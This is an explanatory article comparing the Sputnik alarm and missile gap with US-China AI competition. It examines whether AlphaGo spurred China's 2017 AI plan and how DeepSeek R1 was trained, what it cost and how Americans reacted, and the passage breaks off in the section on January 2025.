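# Great-power technology competition and AI: the Sputnik comparison and the US-China race

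## What is technology competition between great powers, and what did Sputnik start?

Technology competition between great powers is the effort of rival states to lead, or at least keep up, in technologies they expect to matter for military strength and economic growth. A great power is a state strong enough that others must plan around it. Today the great powers are mainly the United States and China, and during the Cold War they were the United States and the Soviet Union. The competition becomes a technology race when each side speeds up because it believes that coming second would harm it. Because a race depends on this belief, it can begin and continue for years while one side badly misjudges the other.

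Scholars of international relations explain much of this behaviour with the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state acts to make itself safer, its rival cannot tell whether the action is defensive, so it feels less safe and responds in kind. Both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. The dilemma is most severe when the same equipment can be used for both attack and defence, and when striking first brings an advantage.

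The best-known case began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's visible technical success that supposedly shocks a country into a national effort. In artificial intelligence (AI), commentators have applied the phrase to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from a Google company, for its effect on China, and to the Chinese company DeepSeek for its effect on the United States. Both comparisons rely on a popular account of the events of 1957 that is only partly right.

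### How a race feeds itself

A technology race between great powers starts with a signal of a rival's strength, such as a weapons test, a rocket launch, a new product or a boast. The signal is nearly always incomplete, because governments and companies hide much of what they can do. Officials, journalists and voters infer the rest and come to perceive a threat. According to the Eisenhower Library, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans widely believed that a country able to orbit a satellite could probably also reach the United States with nuclear missiles.

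The country then responds with funding, new agencies, trade restrictions and perhaps looser domestic rules. The people who shape this response often have their own motives, such as an election or a military service's share of the defence budget. The rival government can see the new programmes but can only guess at the motives, so it treats the response as a new sign of strength or hostility, and the loop starts again with the rival's own response.

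*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a similar circle in AI, in which politicians use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and institutions, and later cite the results as proof that the race is real. The paper compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. This comparison is evidence about how people argue, so it doesn't show how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

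The loop is not inevitable. Better intelligence can correct a mistaken view of the threat, or a government can decline to respond, as President Dwight Eisenhower tried to do in 1957, with limited success.

### The satellite and the alarm

Sputnik 1 went into orbit on 4 October 1957. It measured 58 centimetres across, weighed 83.6 kilograms and circled the Earth in about 98 minutes, according to NASA's *The Dawn of the Space Age*. Both superpowers had announced satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

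The United States could probably have launched sooner than it did. In 1955 Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard, a Navy project with two rocket stages still in development, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and promised a launch a year earlier. According to Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, the administration chose Vanguard because it offered better instruments, kept missile technology out of Soviet sight and would not slow the missile programmes, which had priority. Eisenhower also wanted a harmless scientific satellite to establish that spacecraft may pass over any country, because the United States hoped to fly reconnaissance satellites later. Sputnik established this for him when it crossed almost every nation on Earth and no government protested. After a conversation with the president on 8 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles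 noted that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to a NASA history of the period.

None of this calmed the public. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air", and many Americans thought the remark showed he was out of touch. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon", a missile able to carry hydrogen bombs across oceans. The editor of *Aviation Week* wrote of a "technological race" in which a much poorer country had drawn level and perhaps gone ahead. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. According to the same NASA account, he saw the launch as both a national problem and an issue that could advance his career and his party.

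In Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments*, Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, dates the full force of American concern to two events after the first Sputnik launch. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, carrying a 508-kilogram payload that included a dog, and in December the first Vanguard satellite exploded with its rocket on the launch pad. The first American satellite, Explorer, reached orbit on 31 January 1958.

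At a National Security Council meeting on 10 October 1957, participants disagreed about whether the United States should race the Soviets at all. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said he was anxious to keep American scientists out of a contest to accomplish everything before the Russians did. Eisenhower agreed and told those present to stand by the existing satellite plan. Arthur Larson wondered whether the country could tolerate losing repeatedly, and suggested planning to be first with a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower answered that the United States could not set out to beat the Soviets in every branch of science.

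Within a year, policy had moved considerably closer to Larson's position. On 7 February 1958 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, established the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to sponsor military research. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first tasks as space technology, ballistic missile defence and solid rocket fuels. Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA as a civilian space agency, and the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into students and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. According to the State Department's *Sputnik, 1957*, talk of a treaty to ban nuclear tests also faded for several years as both countries pressed on with new weapons.

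### The missile gap

The alarm over Sputnik came from fear of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957. Eisenhower told reporters, in remarks archived by the American Presidency Project, that satellites and missiles were only indirectly related, and in the American case not at all. This was true of Vanguard, the American satellite programme. But the Soviets had joined their satellite and missile programmes, as the intelligence chief Allen Dulles told the National Security Council, so the public was right to read Sputnik as evidence of a powerful Soviet rocket. Its mistake was to infer from one working rocket that the Soviets had a large force of missiles ready to fire.

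Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, said in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. American intelligence agencies had little evidence to check his claim against, and their estimates differed widely. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, compares the forecasts in a 1960 estimate. The Air Force expected the Soviets to have 35 ICBMs by the middle of that year and about 200 a year later. The Army and Navy expected a few by mid-1960 and about 50 a year later. The CIA's forecast was in between, and all of them were too high. Bird and Bird point out that the most inflated figures came from the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Democrats campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and John F. Kennedy won the presidency.

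Eisenhower's government had reason to doubt the missile gap but could not disprove it. The U-2 spy plane had photographed the Soviet test ranges but not most of the areas where missiles might be deployed, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. To show that the missiles did not exist, analysts needed pictures of nearly every place that could hold them. Corona reconnaissance satellites began supplying those pictures in August 1960, and the first fully successful one returned more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

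By September 1961 American agencies were sharply lowering their estimates of Soviet missile launchers. According to a memorandum in the State Department's published records, opinions in mid-1961 had ranged from "a few" to 125, and the main estimate of 50 to 100 was probably too high. The new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the number at 10 to 25, though Air Force intelligence dissented and held to about 50. The United States had deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

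That conclusion applies only to intercontinental missiles. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

The Soviet side of the loop is harder to establish. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech, partly, as he later told the broadcaster WGBH, to show Khrushchev that the United States did not feel weak. Soviet forces then grew quickly. American analysts counted 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers in October 1963, according to another State Department document, and 1,527 in October 1972, according to a declassified estimate on the archive site The Black Vault. In the 1961 estimate, analysts had expected the spread of protected American missile sites to influence Soviet plans, as the security dilemma would predict. But they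 also believed that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers. The build-up is therefore consistent with the loop but does not prove that American missiles caused it.

### Three tests for a Sputnik moment

The events of 1957 to 1961 suggest three questions to put to any later claim of a Sputnik moment.

**Did the event come as a surprise?** The launch astonished the public, but the American government had expected a satellite, although it had underestimated Soviet rockets. American intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so before the end of the year. Six days after the launch, Dulles told the National Security Council that it "had not come as a surprise". However, the introduction to David (2020), a Smithsonian curator's study of early intelligence on Soviet missiles, lists Sputnik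 among the breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. Ryan and Keeley offer a way to reconcile these accounts by distinguishing strategic warning, which the government had because it knew a satellite was coming, from tactical warning of the day, which it lacked. They were writing in the journal of the CIA, which has an interest in clearing itself, but the minutes of the 1957 meeting support their main point. According to the same minutes, Quarles admitted that Soviet rocketry was better than his department had thought.

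Sputnik's effect on policy is clearest in the case of ARPA, which was founded four months after the launch. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* traces the agency's origin to it. The effect on the National Defense Education Act is less certain, and Sputnik probably explains when the act passed better than what was in it. Its House sponsor, Carl Elliott, had entered Congress after the 1948 election intending to create scholarships, a former aide told WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. School reform had been under discussion for most of a decade before Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1958, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007). After the launch, a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and the sponsors put "Defense" in the title, according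 to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

The growth in federal research and development (R&D) funding after Sputnik also cannot all be attributed to the satellite, because funding had already more than doubled in the four years up to the launch. R&D covers basic research, applied research and the development of new products and processes. Federal funding for it rose from $2.8 billion in 1953 to $6.2 billion in 1957, not adjusted for inflation, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026).

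**Was the rival's lead real?** The answer depends on what is being measured. In late 1957 the Soviet Union was ahead in putting heavy objects into orbit, but a few years later it was behind in deployed ICBMs, the quantity that frightened Americans most. Policy can change just as much in response to an imaginary lead as to a real one, so a change in policy doesn't show how strong the rival actually was.

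### The United States and China, 2016 to 2026

The current US-China rivalry has included competition in research, restrictions on trade and, recently, talks between the two presidents. American restrictions rely largely on export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo defeats the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. |
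| July 2017 | China publishes its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which aims at world leadership by 2030. |
| 2018 | The US government creates a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to advise the White House on research priorities. |
| May 2019 | The US Commerce Department restricts sales of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. |
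| 2020 | The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act requires a national AI strategy and authorises more federal AI research. |
| August 2022 | The CHIPS and Science Act authorises over $280 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and tightens them a year later. |
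| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and American politicians speak of a Sputnik moment. |
| July 2026 | The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, which revives the American debate about who is ahead. |
| September 2026 | President Xi Jinping visits President Donald Trump in Washington. |
| November 2026 | The two presidents plan a further meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, with AI among the expected subjects. |

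## Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean whom many considered the best Go player of the previous decade, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world. Less than two months after the second match, China's government published the 2017 AI plan. Many writers have linked these events, saying that the shock of seeing a Western machine master a Chinese game pushed the country into a national effort. This account has the order of events right but leaves out what Chinese companies and officials had begun before either match, and what the American government published between the two.

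### The program and the game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround the other's stones. The investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the rules fit into nine sentences, but the number of possible positions exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. A computer cannot search through that many. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching, with purpose-built hardware and rules of thumb from strong players, and its methods were of little use outside chess.

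DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, took another approach. AlphaGo relies on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Elsa Kania explains in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that its policy networks select moves and its value networks evaluate positions, so the program can concentrate on a small share of the possible continuations. DeepMind trained the networks on games between human experts and games AlphaGo played against itself. Kai-Fu Lee thinks the result mattered beyond Go because the same family of techniques, deep learning, was already being used to recognise faces and speech and to decide on loans.

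Go also has a standing in China that chess lacks in the West. The game is believed to be more than 2,500 years old, and in ancient China it was one of four arts every scholar had to master. Players win by patient encirclement, which makes the game a natural comparison for military strategy.

### Seoul and Wuzhen

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. Kai-Fu Lee says more than 280 million people in China watched the five games, while most Americans barely noticed the match. The result was a surprise because, as Quartz reported, people as late as 2014 had expected a machine this strong to be another decade away. In that respect, AlphaGo fits the idea of a Sputnik moment better than Sputnik does, since the American government had known that a Soviet satellite was coming.

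The second match took place in Wuzhen, in eastern China, at the Future of Go Summit, which Google hosted. Ke Jie, who was 19, lost the best-of-three match when he lost the second game on 25 May 2017, according to Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017). He also lost the third game.

Few people in China can have watched the match live, whereas Americans in 1957 could look for Sputnik in the night sky and tune in to its radio signal. Kania quotes censors instructing websites that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception", although official media covered it extensively. She suspects that the reason was Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking and was now trying to win Beijing's favor so that it could return. Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, suggests that officials wanted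 to spare national pride. Neither explanation fits a government trying to rouse the public with a shared humiliation.

Later accounts omit the ban. Newsweek (2019) described Ke Jie losing "with most of China watching", which confuses his 2017 match with the 2016 one in Seoul. The large Chinese audience that people often cite as evidence of a national shock watched the Seoul match. Officials could follow the 2017 games despite the ban, so the loss may still have shocked them.

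### Two professors and an investor

The Sputnik comparison began to circulate widely in July 2017, in the week China released its plan. The New York Times had spoken to two unnamed professors who advised the Chinese government on AI. According to Quartz's account of the Times article, they said the Go defeats had played a role in the government's ambitions. Ding, citing the same article, adds that they called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider AI strategy.

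Later reports stated the claim more strongly. On 24 July Clark (2017) stated as fact in the newsletter Import AI that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment", citing the Times. In early August The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) wrote of a "second Sputnik" and said that the games had galvanised Chinese politicians, again relying on the two professors. These reports are therefore not independent, since they rest on one newspaper article and two anonymous people. The professors were well placed to know because they had helped to shape the plan, but nobody can ask them which officials changed their minds, or about what.

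Kai-Fu Lee's book developed the comparison most fully. Lee watched the reaction from Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where his venture capital fund has its offices. He describes a chain of effects that began when the Seoul match set off an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight. Investors, founders and students turned to AI, and some companies merely relabelled themselves to benefit from the excitement. In his account, the government's plan followed soon after Ke Jie's defeat, and venture capital poured in.

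He is a good witness to the excitement among people in his own business, though he also had money in the sector he was describing. His only evidence that the matches led to the government's plan is the sequence of dates. He is still more careful than many who cite him, since he grants that the buzz "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

Later accounts soon dropped that reservation. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the 2016 match a jolt as dramatic as the Soviet launch. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations says China learned from AlphaGo that AI would decide future economic and military superiority and that China was behind. South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* says the state was spurred into action by Ke Jie's defeat, fourteen months after the 2016 match. The disagreement matters because China made most of the relevant decisions between the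 two matches.

The phrase spread on little evidence partly because it was useful to many people. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Bingchun Meng (2023) studies Chinese policy documents, news reports and fieldwork from Shenzhen and Guiyang. She finds that two ways of talking about AI converge in China, that of international capital and that of a state that sees economic development as its task. She argues that in practice the politics of AI develops unevenly, depending on policy, the economics of digital technology and what the main players do. On this reading, "China's Sputnik moment" is political language that an investor can use to attract money and a ministry can use to ask for a budget.

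Americans have found the Sputnik comparison useful too. Right after making it, Clark complained that the United States kept cutting its own science funding. The comparison's usefulness is a reason to look for evidence from before the phrase became popular, though it doesn't make the claim false.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the 2017 AI plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three dated goals, each with targets for the size of the industry. Ding points out that these targets refer to gross output. Gross output counts sales to other industries as well as to final users, so it is larger than the industry's contribution to GDP.

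| Target year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

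At the exchange rate Ding used, the core target for 2030 was about $151 billion. One market research firm expected the core industry's output to reach about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so even the first target required tenfold growth in three years. The distinction between "core" and "related" was never clear. The plan also called for initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and for initial laws and the ability to assess the safety of AI by 2025.

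Rivalry is prominent in the text. The State Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and warns that the major developed countries are adopting AI strategies to strengthen their economies and protect their security. It admits that China lags in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, but claims that the country ranks second in the world for research papers and patents and leads in speech and image recognition. So the foreign lead that AlphaGo displayed was real, but it did not extend across the whole field. Ding's index, a rough first estimate based on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, put China's share of the world's AI capability at 17 per cent and the United States' share at 33 per cent.

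The chapter on China's strategic situation, where a formative shock would most naturally appear, mentions other countries' strategies and China's own earlier programmes but not AlphaGo. Official documents rarely dwell on embarrassments, so the omission is only weak evidence against the Sputnik story.

Much of the rest of the plan concerns problems at home. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis the plan's translators published alongside their translation, Rogier Creemers argues that the plan is "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning. Sending a person to the Moon and back was a single clear objective, while the Chinese plan was closer to a wish list, with little on how to achieve its goals apart from spending money. Creemers thinks some passages are there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Chinese leaders hoped that AI would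 hold down the cost of health care for an ageing population, ease traffic in the big cities and make civil servants more accountable, as well as help modernise the military.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the other translators, point to the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning. An earlier AI plan had made four agencies responsible for advancing the industry. The new plan put its implementation office inside that ministry and, according to Ding, did not mention the other three. A foreign rival's progress was useful to officials competing at home, as in the American missile gap, though in a milder way.

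### Signs that the 2016 match changed minds

The Seoul match did attract public attention in China. The largest jump in 2016 in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, came right after AlphaGo's victory, according to a Wuzhen Institute report that Ding cites. But searches measure curiosity, and a widely watched match would be expected to increase them even if no official cared about it.

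The reaction of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is better evidence. In April 2016, within weeks of the match, military thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission held a workshop on what AlphaGo's win meant for command and decision-making. We still have a summary of their views, and it dates from more than a year before anyone quoted the two professors, so the later story cannot have shaped it.

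Kania, who has studied these writings, observes that the PLA usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars but in this case drew them from a game. Chinese strategists took AlphaGo as proof that a machine could analyse a complex contest at least as well as a human commander. Some expected battles to move too fast for people to follow, which would make human control of every decision a handicap. Liu Guozhi, the general who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, spoke of a coming era of "intelligentization", in which warfare would be organised around AI instead of information networks.

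Even so, the PLA was interested in AI before AlphaGo. In 2014 the US Department of Defense announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping America's military lead through new technology. Ding reports that Chinese defence planners followed it closely and responded by putting more money into AI. The match gave them a vivid example of something they were already worried about. The workshop is also weak evidence that the match led to the national plan, which is devoted largely to industry and public services.

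The timing also offers some support for the Sputnik story. In March 2016 China adopted its 13th Five-Year Plan, the framework for policy until 2020. The State Council's *13th Five Year Plan* (2016) lists fifteen science and technology programmes to run until 2030, including brain science, big data, and smart manufacturing and robotics, but none specifically for AI. *China puts development of aircraft engines high on agenda, military expert says* (Yuan, 2016) shows that the draft was already public on 8 March, the day before AlphaGo played its first game against Lee Sedol. The list therefore gives a fair picture of Beijing's priorities just before the match. Less than a year later, the government added AI as a sixteenth programme.

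### What China had already begun

Chinese companies were investing in AI years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Baidu says in WIPO's *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* that it started working on AI in 2010 and opened a deep learning institute in 2013. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a leading American researcher, and planned to spend $300 million over five years on a Silicon Valley laboratory and development office. In the week of Ke Jie's defeat, Mozur and Markoff (2017) wrote in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States. China could not have got that close in the fourteen months between the two matches.

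Baidu's founder, Robin Li, also tried to involve the state. In March 2015, as a delegate to a national advisory body, he proposed a government project called "China Brain", arguing that AI would make a nation more competitive (Meng Jing, 2015, *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*). He compared the project's scale to the Apollo Moon programme and invited the military to take part (Perez, *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans*). The space-race analogy was therefore in use in Chinese AI policy a year before AlphaGo gave people a reason to use it, and it came from a businessman who wanted public support for a field in which his company was strong.

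Government policy followed the "China Brain" proposal within months. In July 2015 the State Council issued its "Internet Plus" guidelines, which aimed to spread internet technology through the whole economy. DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015) lists AI as the last of eleven areas for action. Its AI section calls for computing clusters for deep learning, large databases for training, and Chinese companies that lead the world in AI.

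In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, four government agencies issued a three-year plan for AI. CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* opens by stating that its purpose is to carry out the 2015 guidelines, and the two texts match closely. Both call for training databases of images, sound and maps, and for computing clusters that can support deep learning on a very large scale. Both also cover smart homes, vehicles, security systems, wearable devices and robots. The plan adds detail, projects and a deadline of 2018. AlphaGo may have led officials to act sooner, but most of the plan's content came from the guidelines issued ten months earlier.

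The months after the match are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with a sudden national awakening. In July 2016 the State Council published its five-year plan for science and technology. The opening survey of CSET's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) lists AI among several fast-moving fields, including biotechnology, clean energy and new materials. The fifteen large programmes announced that month still did not include AI. Eisenhower's government had set up ARPA within four months of Sputnik, but Chinese science planners had not yet given AI a programme four months after the Seoul match. Part of the delay may be procedural, since ministries cannot easily reopen a list settled in March, but it is still hard to reconcile with an immediate change of strategy.

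The government's attention to AI rose sharply the following winter. A plan for emerging industries, published in December 2016, ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, by Ding's count. In February 2017 the government made "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, its sixteenth large programme. The same month, the state planning commission agreed to fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu. In March the premier, Li Keqiang, mentioned AI for the first time in the government's annual work report, which officials and investors read closely for signs of priorities. By then, *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (He, 2017) could refer to "China's push for AI research" as something readers knew about.

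All of this happened before Ke Jie played in Wuzhen. The State Council finished its plan about six weeks after he lost. An earlier science and technology plan, issued in 2006, involved some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers, and scientists were publicly criticising a draft more than a year before its release. Nobody could have conceived, negotiated and written the 2017 plan in six weeks. Ke Jie's defeat can at most have influenced its final wording or its reception.

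### The American reports of 2016

President Obama's White House published three reports on AI, beginning in October 2016. They covered the technology's future, a federal research strategy, and automation's effects on the economy. Searches for AI on Baidu jumped again that October. According to Ding in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), some Chinese policymakers concluded from the reports that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI and in recognising its strategic value.

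In the same article, Kania says that the reports got more attention in China than in the United States, and that people in China took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy. No such strategy appeared at the time, and President Trump's February 2019 order on AI provided no new money. But many of the ideas in the American reports turned up in Chinese plans, and some analysts infer from the similarities that the drafters of the 2017 plan knew the reports well.

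China's reaction to the American reports is a clearer case of one state responding to another than its reaction to the Go matches. Sputnik was launched by a rival government, but AlphaGo came from a company in Britain with an American owner, so an official in Beijing had to infer that it was a move by the United States. In the reports, the American government described its own intentions. The description was incomplete, and Chinese readers took it to mean more than it did, as often happens in a security dilemma. China then responded with a programme far larger than the one it believed it was answering, and Americans such as Clark soon cited that programme as a reason for the United States to spend more.

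Chinese writing from the period fits this account. Scholars at a research institute of the technology company Tencent and a government think tank surveyed other countries' AI policies in a book that Ding translated in part. They called the United States the undoubted forerunner and wrote that China had followed it and Canada in releasing a national strategy. The State Council's reference to the plans of "major developed countries" also fits this account.

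The second jump in searches coincided with the American report, but the figures cannot show that the report caused it. The documents may also resemble each other because their authors faced the same technology. Ding also warns about mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that another government reacts to events as one's own would.

### Cause, accelerator or later story

These dates show that AlphaGo did not cause China's national AI effort. The State Council had made AI an area for action eight months before the Seoul match, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that the big technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. The case for the Wuzhen match is even weaker. People came to see it as the trigger in hindsight, partly because of the drama of a Chinese champion losing on Chinese soil a few weeks before the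 plan appeared.

The Seoul match more plausibly sped up China's AI policy. AI went from the bottom of the "Internet Plus" list in 2015 to a national plan of its own in 2017, and earlier programmes do not explain that rise. The military workshop shows that the match impressed at least one important group of officials within weeks, and the two professors report that it impressed others. How much sooner the plan came as a result is unknown. AI's priority rose most sharply after the American reports, not directly after the match, but the match may well have made officials readier to see those reports as a threat.

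There are no public minutes of the State Council's discussions in 2016 comparable to those of Eisenhower's meeting in October 1957. Without such a record, it is impossible to separate the effects of the AlphaGo match, a White House report, and a ministry's wish to stay important.

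## Was DeepSeek a Sputnik moment for the United States?

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. Within a week, American technology shares had plunged, and investors and senators were comparing the release to Sputnik. R1 showed that Chinese developers were closer behind than many Americans had assumed, but it did not put China ahead. The American commitments that people often link to the alarm came a few days before it.

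### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek published R1's training method and released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

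Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes a way to do without them. DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had finished in December 2024, and had it write 16 answers to each question. A simple program rewarded answers that were correct and properly laid out, and ignored the reasoning in between. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the other 15:

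advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more. Because answers are scored against each other, the developer also doesn't need to train a second large model to evaluate them.

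This training by reward, called reinforcement learning, produced a trial model, R1-Zero. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, about 800,000 further training samples and more reinforcement learning. Reports that the company used no human examples are therefore true only of R1-Zero.

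| Test | Subject | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (% correct) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (percentile among human entrants) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (% correct) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Practical coding (% correct) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts (% correct) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

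DeepSeek compiled these scores and took o1's from OpenAI's own reports. On Chatbot Arena, an outside site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, R1 shared first place on 24 January in the ranking that adjusts for differences in style. But Alice Han, in Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, cites signs that R1 did worse in private tests on real-world tasks than its published scores suggested.

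### What the cost figure covered

The training cost struck people at least as much as the scores did. Most of them quoted $5.576 million, which is the figure the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report warns that the figure covers only the official training run, not the earlier research or trial experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips.

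DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. The additional training took 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3.

The V3 figure is believable as a figure for the final training run alone. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But developing a model involves other costs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another openly released model, explains that developers must repeat reinforcement learning experiments to find settings that work, and must test the model again at each stage. Many comparisons in January 2025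 left out these costs and set DeepSeek's final run beside figures such as the "much more" than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned in 2023 without saying what it included.

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China after the United States banned sales of its stronger A100 and H100 chips there in October 2022. A year later Washington banned the H800 as well. DeepSeek admitted in the *Nature* version that it owned A100s and had used them for early experiments with a smaller model. According to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, American officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true, since a company can own chips it did not use for a particular model.

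### The last week of January

On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (NTD, *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*). The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, about 17 per cent. Investors feared that developers who could do more with less would buy fewer Nvidia chips. That fear implied that Americans had been planning to spend too much on AI.

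Politicians drew the opposite lesson. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase on 27 January, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said the news was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress". In a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he warned that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", and asked for legislation and investment.

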